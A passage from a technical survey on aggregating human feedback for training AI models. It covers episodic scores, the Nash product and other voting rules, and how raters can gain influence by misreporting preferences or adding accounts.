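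Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, instead ask the rater for one score at the end of each episode, on a scale of a few levels from 0 to K − 1. The chance of each score depends on known features of the whole episode, so a late mistake can lower the score no matter how well the earlier steps went. The algorithm estimates how the features affect the scores, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the policy with the highest resulting estimate. Elahi and colleagues prove that its total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

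The proof assumes that the developer knows how the agent's actions change its surroundings, and that the weights on the features have a total size of at most B. The bound contains a factor of e^(8B), so raising B by 1 multiplies it by at least about 3,000. The proof also needs a certain matrix to be invertible. As the paper defines it, the matrix never is, because adding the same vector to the weights of every score level doesn't change the probabilities. Fixing one level's weights at zero should repair this. Even then, with four score levels and B = 1, the bound exceeds the worst possible shortfall until well over a trillion episodes have passed.

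The method did much better in practice than this suggests. It learned a good policy within 6,000 episodes on an 8 × 8 grid where an agent collects three coins, reaches a goal and avoids a danger square. For these runs, Elahi and colleagues replaced the theoretical uncertainty bonus with a much smaller one and considered only policies that depend on the current position and not on what the agent did earlier in the episode.

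### Scores that compound

An episode score without an upper limit can give one newcomer far more influence than the Nash product normally allows. Suppose two incumbents want a model to use approach A at every step of a task, and each step counts equally for them. The model always uses A, so each incumbent has a utility of 1. A third rater who prefers approach B then joins. This rater's score for an episode starts at 1 and doubles with every step that uses B, so it can reach 1,024 in ten steps and has no limit as tasks get longer.

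If the model chooses B with probability p at each step, independently of the others, the newcomer's average score after ten steps is (1 + p)^10. The Nash product rule maximises

2 · log(1 − p) + 10 · log(1 + p)

The Nash product is largest at p = ⅔, where the incumbents' utility falls from 1 to 0.33. In a task of 100 steps, the best p is 0.96 and their utility falls to 0.04. If the newcomer's utility were just the number of steps that use B, the best p would be ⅓ in both cases. Dividing the newcomer's scores by their maximum doesn't help, because the number of steps enters the formula as a power, and dividing by a constant doesn't change the best p. The 38% limit doesn't protect the incumbents, because it holds only for concave utilities and the newcomer's is not concave.

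The outcome changes if the model chooses one approach at the start of each task and sticks to it. If it chooses B with probability x, the newcomer's average score over ten steps is 1 + 1,023x, and the best x is almost exactly ⅓. The incumbents' score rises from 0.33 to 0.67, and the newcomer's average score rises from 165 to 341. With 100 steps, the best x is still ⅓.

This works because the average over whole episodes is additive, even though the score within an episode is not. If the developer treats each complete episode as one response, the Nash product's guarantees apply again, including the limit on how much one newcomer can harm an incumbent. But there are far more possible episodes than steps, and the policy needs memory to keep to its choice, which the kind that Elahi and colleagues trained lacks. The approach also does little for raters who judge a model by its performance on its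 worst prompt, because different prompts belong to different conversations. The model would have to make one random choice for all its users and keep to it.

Taking the logarithm of each episode's score before averaging would also bring the newcomer back to p = ⅓, since the logarithm rises by the same amount each time the score doubles. But it changes what the newcomer is taken to want when the result is uncertain. An even chance of 1 or 1,024 has an average of 512.5, but on the logarithmic scale it is worth only as much as a guaranteed 32.

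Nobody seems to have studied disagreement between raters, whole-episode scores and a changing rater pool together. Early and colleagues simulate a single source of feedback, as do Elahi and colleagues. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows for corrupted feedback and for policies that depend on the history of an episode, but it assumes one fixed reward model behind the scores. Such a model can only treat a newcomer with different values as a source of error. Methods that keep a separate reward for each rater, such as Zhong and colleagues', assume that a policy's value is an average over single answers. A first experiment could give several simulated raters different episode scores in the key-and-treasure task, add another rater, and compare the existing raters' scores when the model commits to one approach per episode with their scores when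 it chooses again at every step.

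## Raters who misreport or join to gain influence

The guarantees described so far assume that raters report their real preferences and that each person appears in the pool only once. A rater who cares how the model behaves may have reason to break both assumptions. She could hide some of her preferences, open a second account or sign up her friends. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome they like better by misreporting.

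### Three properties that no rule combines

Suppose again that raters either like or dislike each response. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, showed that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while giving each of n raters a utility of at least 1/n. They conjectured that this remains impossible even if the rule only has to give each rater a utility above zero. Brandl and three co-authors proved the conjecture in 2021.

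A rule can have any two of the three properties of efficiency, strategyproofness and fairness. The utilitarian rule is efficient and, with these ratings, strategyproof, because withholding a vote from a response you like never helps you. But it gives nothing to 49 raters who disagree with the other 51. The Nash product and egalitarian rules are efficient and fair, but raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

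The conditional utilitarian rule, which gives each rater's share to the most popular response they like, is strategyproof and fair but can waste probability. Suppose the first of five raters likes C and D; the second, only D; the third, A and B; the fourth, A and C; and the fifth, B and D. The rule gives D 60%, A 20%, and B and C 10% each. A policy with 70% D and 30% A would be better for the second rater and no worse for the others. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues proved that with 1,000 raters no other policy could multiply everybody's utility by more than about 3.7 compared with this rule. In their simulations, the rule gave slightly higher total utility than the Nash product, so it is a reasonable alternative for a developer who worries about lying.

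### Hiding a popular response

In the earlier example, one rater likes A and B, one likes A and C, one likes B and C, and one likes only C. The Nash product gives C about 64% and A and B about 18% each. If the rater who likes A and C claims to like only A, the rule gives A and C half each and drops B, so the model always gives her something she likes.

| Rater likes | Utility if all are honest | Utility if the A-and-C rater hides C |
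|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.82 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Only C | 0.64 | 0.5 |

Each rater controls 25 percentage points of probability. When she is honest, about 19.5 of hers go to C and 5.5 to A. When she hides that she likes C, all 25 go to A, while the two other raters who like C still give probability to it, so she benefits from C without contributing to it.

The rater who likes B and C can also hide C. If both raters do this, C's probability falls to 25%, A and B get 37.5% each, and both raters end up with a utility of 0.625, less than the 0.82 they would have had if both had been honest. Yet each of them does better by hiding C whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the same lie would lower the first rater's utility from 0.875 to 0.75.

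With graded utilities, a rater can understate how much she values a compromise instead of hiding that she values it at all. In the earlier example, two raters prefer A and B respectively but both value the compromise C at 0.6, so the Nash product always gives C. If rater 1 reports that C is worth 0.45, the policy shifts towards A and her true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.64. If she reports 0.35, the policy becomes an even mix of A and B, and her true utility falls to 0.5. To lie well, she needs to know a lot about the other raters.

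### How much one lie can gain

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), Aziz and colleagues used the incentive ratio, which is the largest factor by which any rater in any pool can multiply their own utility by misreporting. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The Nash product has a ratio of 2 for both like-or-dislike ratings and nonnegative concave utilities.

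The proof uses two facts from the previous section. First, adding one rater lowers the product of the others' utilities by at most a factor of e, whatever that rater reports. Second, if the honest policy is replaced by any other, the n raters' ratios of new to old utility add up to at most n. The others' product under the honest policy is no higher than it would be without the liar, and their product after the lie is at least 1/e of what it would be without the liar. The others' ratios therefore multiply to at least 1/e, which means that they add up to more than n − 2, so the liar's own ratio is below 2.

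A rater can nearly double her utility by misreporting. In one of the paper's examples, a rater likes a popular response and one of twenty others that a rival group likes equally. With 821 raters, her utility is at most 0.54 if she is honest and 1 if she hides that she likes the popular response. No rule that satisfies average fair share can limit this gain to a factor below 2, and neither can any rule that maximises the sum of a strictly concave function of the utilities, however close it is to the utilitarian rule.

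The paper also reports simulations of pools of 100 raters and ten responses under three models of opinion, and identifies the rater in each pool who could gain most. The payment rule in the table is the simpler one from an earlier section. It repeatedly gives the most-liked response all of its supporters' shares.

| Rule | Worst-case ratio | Average gain of the best-placed rater |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 2 | 11–18% |
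| Egalitarian | Grows with the number of responses | 73–74% |
| Payment rule | Grows with the number of raters | 29–152% |

Under the Nash product, at least one rater in every one of these pools could gain by lying, so the ratio limits the size of the gain but doesn't make profitable lies rare. It also doesn't protect against a rater who already has more than half of her maximum utility, since she could not double it anyway. The ratio is also a poor measure of the harm to any one other rater. In the four-rater example, the liar gained 22% and the rater who likes B and C lost 39%.

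The limit also depends on what the developer lets raters report. Suppose a rater's true utility is the number of steps that use approach B, but she reports scores that double with each such step, like the newcomer in the previous section. In a 100-step task, her misreport raises the use of B under the Nash product from 33% to 96%, nearly tripling her utility. The theorem doesn't apply because the utility she reports is not concave. For raters who lie together, the paper proves that no group can more than double every member's utility, but some members could gain more than that if others gain less.

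### Extra accounts and recruits

The incentive ratio takes the number of raters as fixed. Suppose six raters like only A, four like only B, and one of the four opens more accounts. The table shows the probability of B.

| Accounts for A and B | Utilitarian | Nash product | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 6 and 5 | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| 6 and 7 | 100% | 54% | 50% |
| 6 and 40 | 100% | 87% | 50% |

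Extra accounts don't change the result under the utilitarian rule until they tip the majority, and then they determine it entirely. Each extra account shifts the result a little under the Nash product. The egalitarian rule ignores exact copies, but a rater can manipulate it by opening accounts that falsely report different preferences from one another. Suppose one rater likes only X and another likes Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The egalitarian rule splits the probability evenly between the two raters. If the second rater instead opens three accounts and reports liking a different Y response from each, X's share falls to 25% and the Y responses' combined share rises to 75%.

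No voting rule can both ignore duplicate accounts and give weight to the number of people who prefer each answer. Suppose a rule treats two answers alike and at least one account supports each. If an extra account for A raised A's probability, one of A's supporters could gain by opening it. If it lowered A's probability, a real newcomer who prefers A would do better to stay away. A rule that avoids both problems must therefore ignore the extra account, and the same argument applies to every further account. A pool split 999 to 1 then gets the same policy as a pool split 1 to 1, which gives each answer a probability of one half.

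*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) proves a version of this result for any number of options, with voters who rank them. A rule of this kind may sometimes choose an option completely at random. Otherwise, it must draw two options at random and pick the one that every voter prefers, or toss a coin if voters disagree.

The result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, study what voting rules can achieve when each extra vote has a cost. Under the Nash product, even a small cost can deter people from adding accounts to a large pool, because each account has little effect. If 100 of 1,000 raters like only B, one more account raises B's probability from 10% to 10.09%, and reaching 20% takes 125 extra accounts. But if raters are paid, a second account may earn a second wage, so adding one can be profitable.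 Under pooled training, a rater can also gain influence without another account by labeling more.

A rule that weights views by the number of raters who hold them treats nine fake accounts the same as nine friends who share a rater's views. The friends are real people, and if raters have a say because of whom they represent, the friends may deserve one. But if the pool is meant to mirror a population, recruiting friends distorts it just as fake accounts do. The developer has to address both problems outside the rule, by checking identities and by inviting a random sample instead of accepting whoever signs up. Fixed weights for groups also help, because adding raters to one group then cannot reduce the influence of the others.

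A group might also try staying away. Under the Nash product, participation holds for each single newcomer and extends to groups in a weaker form. The product of the group's utilities is at least as high if they all join as if they all stay away, so they cannot all gain from a boycott, though one member might. Suppose the incumbents like only C, one newcomer likes C and another likes only D. If both newcomers stay away, the model always gives C, so the first newcomer would prefer that neither joined. But once the second has joined, she does better to join as well.

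### Training that resists lying

With graded rewards, even the utilitarian rule gives raters a reason to lie, because they can exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two features and two raters, where rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. Answer a scores ½ on both features, and answer b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters report honestly, answer a wins with a total of 1 against ¾, and rater 1 gets ½. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the total for answer a falls to ½, answer b wins, and she gets ¾.

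The paper shows that one such rater can ruin the utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Full protection against misreporting also sacrifices utility. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must in effect follow one fixed rater or choose between two options fixed in advance.

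Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Suppose five raters put weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on caution. If the last one reports 100, the average rises from 0.4 to more than 20, but the median stays at 0.3. She could move the median only by reporting less than 0.3, which would lower it, further from her own weight.

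This works only if the model can vary each feature without affecting the others. That fails if, for example, the model can add detail only by being less concise. When the assumption holds and the estimates are exact, the best policy pushes each feature as far as it can go in the direction of its median weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. This is why the method can reduce welfare. If 60 raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, so the method maximises a feature that makes the pool worse off on average.

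The paper proves that the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater supplies, provided that those comparisons cover all the features well. The shortfall in average utility has two parts: the gap between median and average, and estimation error. Doubling the number of raters reduces the gap by about 30% if the weights are spread fairly evenly around their average, which they are not in the 60–40 pool. It also doubles the estimation error unless every rater supplies four times as many comparisons. New raters can therefore make the result worse for existing raters even when everyone is honest.

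Pooled training gives some protection against misreporting. For choices between two options, it has the same average effect as a lottery that draws one rater and uses her answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this lottery is strategyproof if each rater's chance of being drawn is the same on every question. A rater who is drawn gets the answer she gave, so answering falsely can only hurt her. The protection disappears if raters can raise their chances by labelling more.

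### A limit on what a group can take

The population-proportional method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* does not identify raters, so it cannot take a median over them. Instead, Kim and colleagues proved a limit for groups, which they call population-bounded manipulability. If a share w of raters have the same favourite response, no false ranking by them can raise its probability above (w + 1)/2. That is 55% for a group of 10%, which is a weak guarantee. A tighter limit is

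u / (u + 1 − w)

where u is the favourite's worst result against any rival. If u is 0.3, the same group can reach at most 25%.

In the earlier pool, 40 raters rank the responses A, C, B, another 40 rank them B, C, A, and 20 rank them C, A, B. The method gives A and B 28.6% each and C 42.9%. If the first group falsely ranks C last, C's worst result drops from 60% to 20%, and the policy becomes 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. A's probability is then exactly at the first group's limit. But C, the group's second choice, has become less likely, so lying benefits its members only if they value C at less than half as much as A. The limit applies only to the probability of a group's favourite, and it does not make honesty the best strategy for any individual.

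In a simulation with the film rankings, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under standard training and by 1.2 points under Nash learning. When the method's β was set to 1, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

### Whether real raters do this

None of these papers documents people lying to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume labelers are strategic, and the manipulation rates for the other methods come from simulations. Ghafouri and colleagues found one-sided errors among inconsistent raters, but these could come from carelessness rather than strategy.

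Paid raters may have little reason to misreport their preferences. They earn the same whatever the model does, may never use it, and do not see what other raters choose. Aziz and colleagues also point out that the effort of working out a useful lie may outweigh the gain. This seems right for someone who compares recipes or summaries for an hourly wage. It is weaker for questions about politics or religion, and weaker still for public consultations, where people take part because they care about the result. An advocacy group can also work out a strategy once and give its members instructions. If developers start promising raters a guaranteed share of influence, they make lying more worthwhile than it is in today's anonymous pools.

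Paid raters have a different reason to misreport. Developers may screen out applicants who disagree with them, as OpenAI generally did for InstructGPT. A rater who expects such a check can protect their job by giving the answer the developer wants. Strategyproof training doesn't prevent this, because the rater wants to keep the work and doesn't care about the policy. Raters would then appear to agree more than they do, and newcomers with unusual views would have the most reason to hide them.
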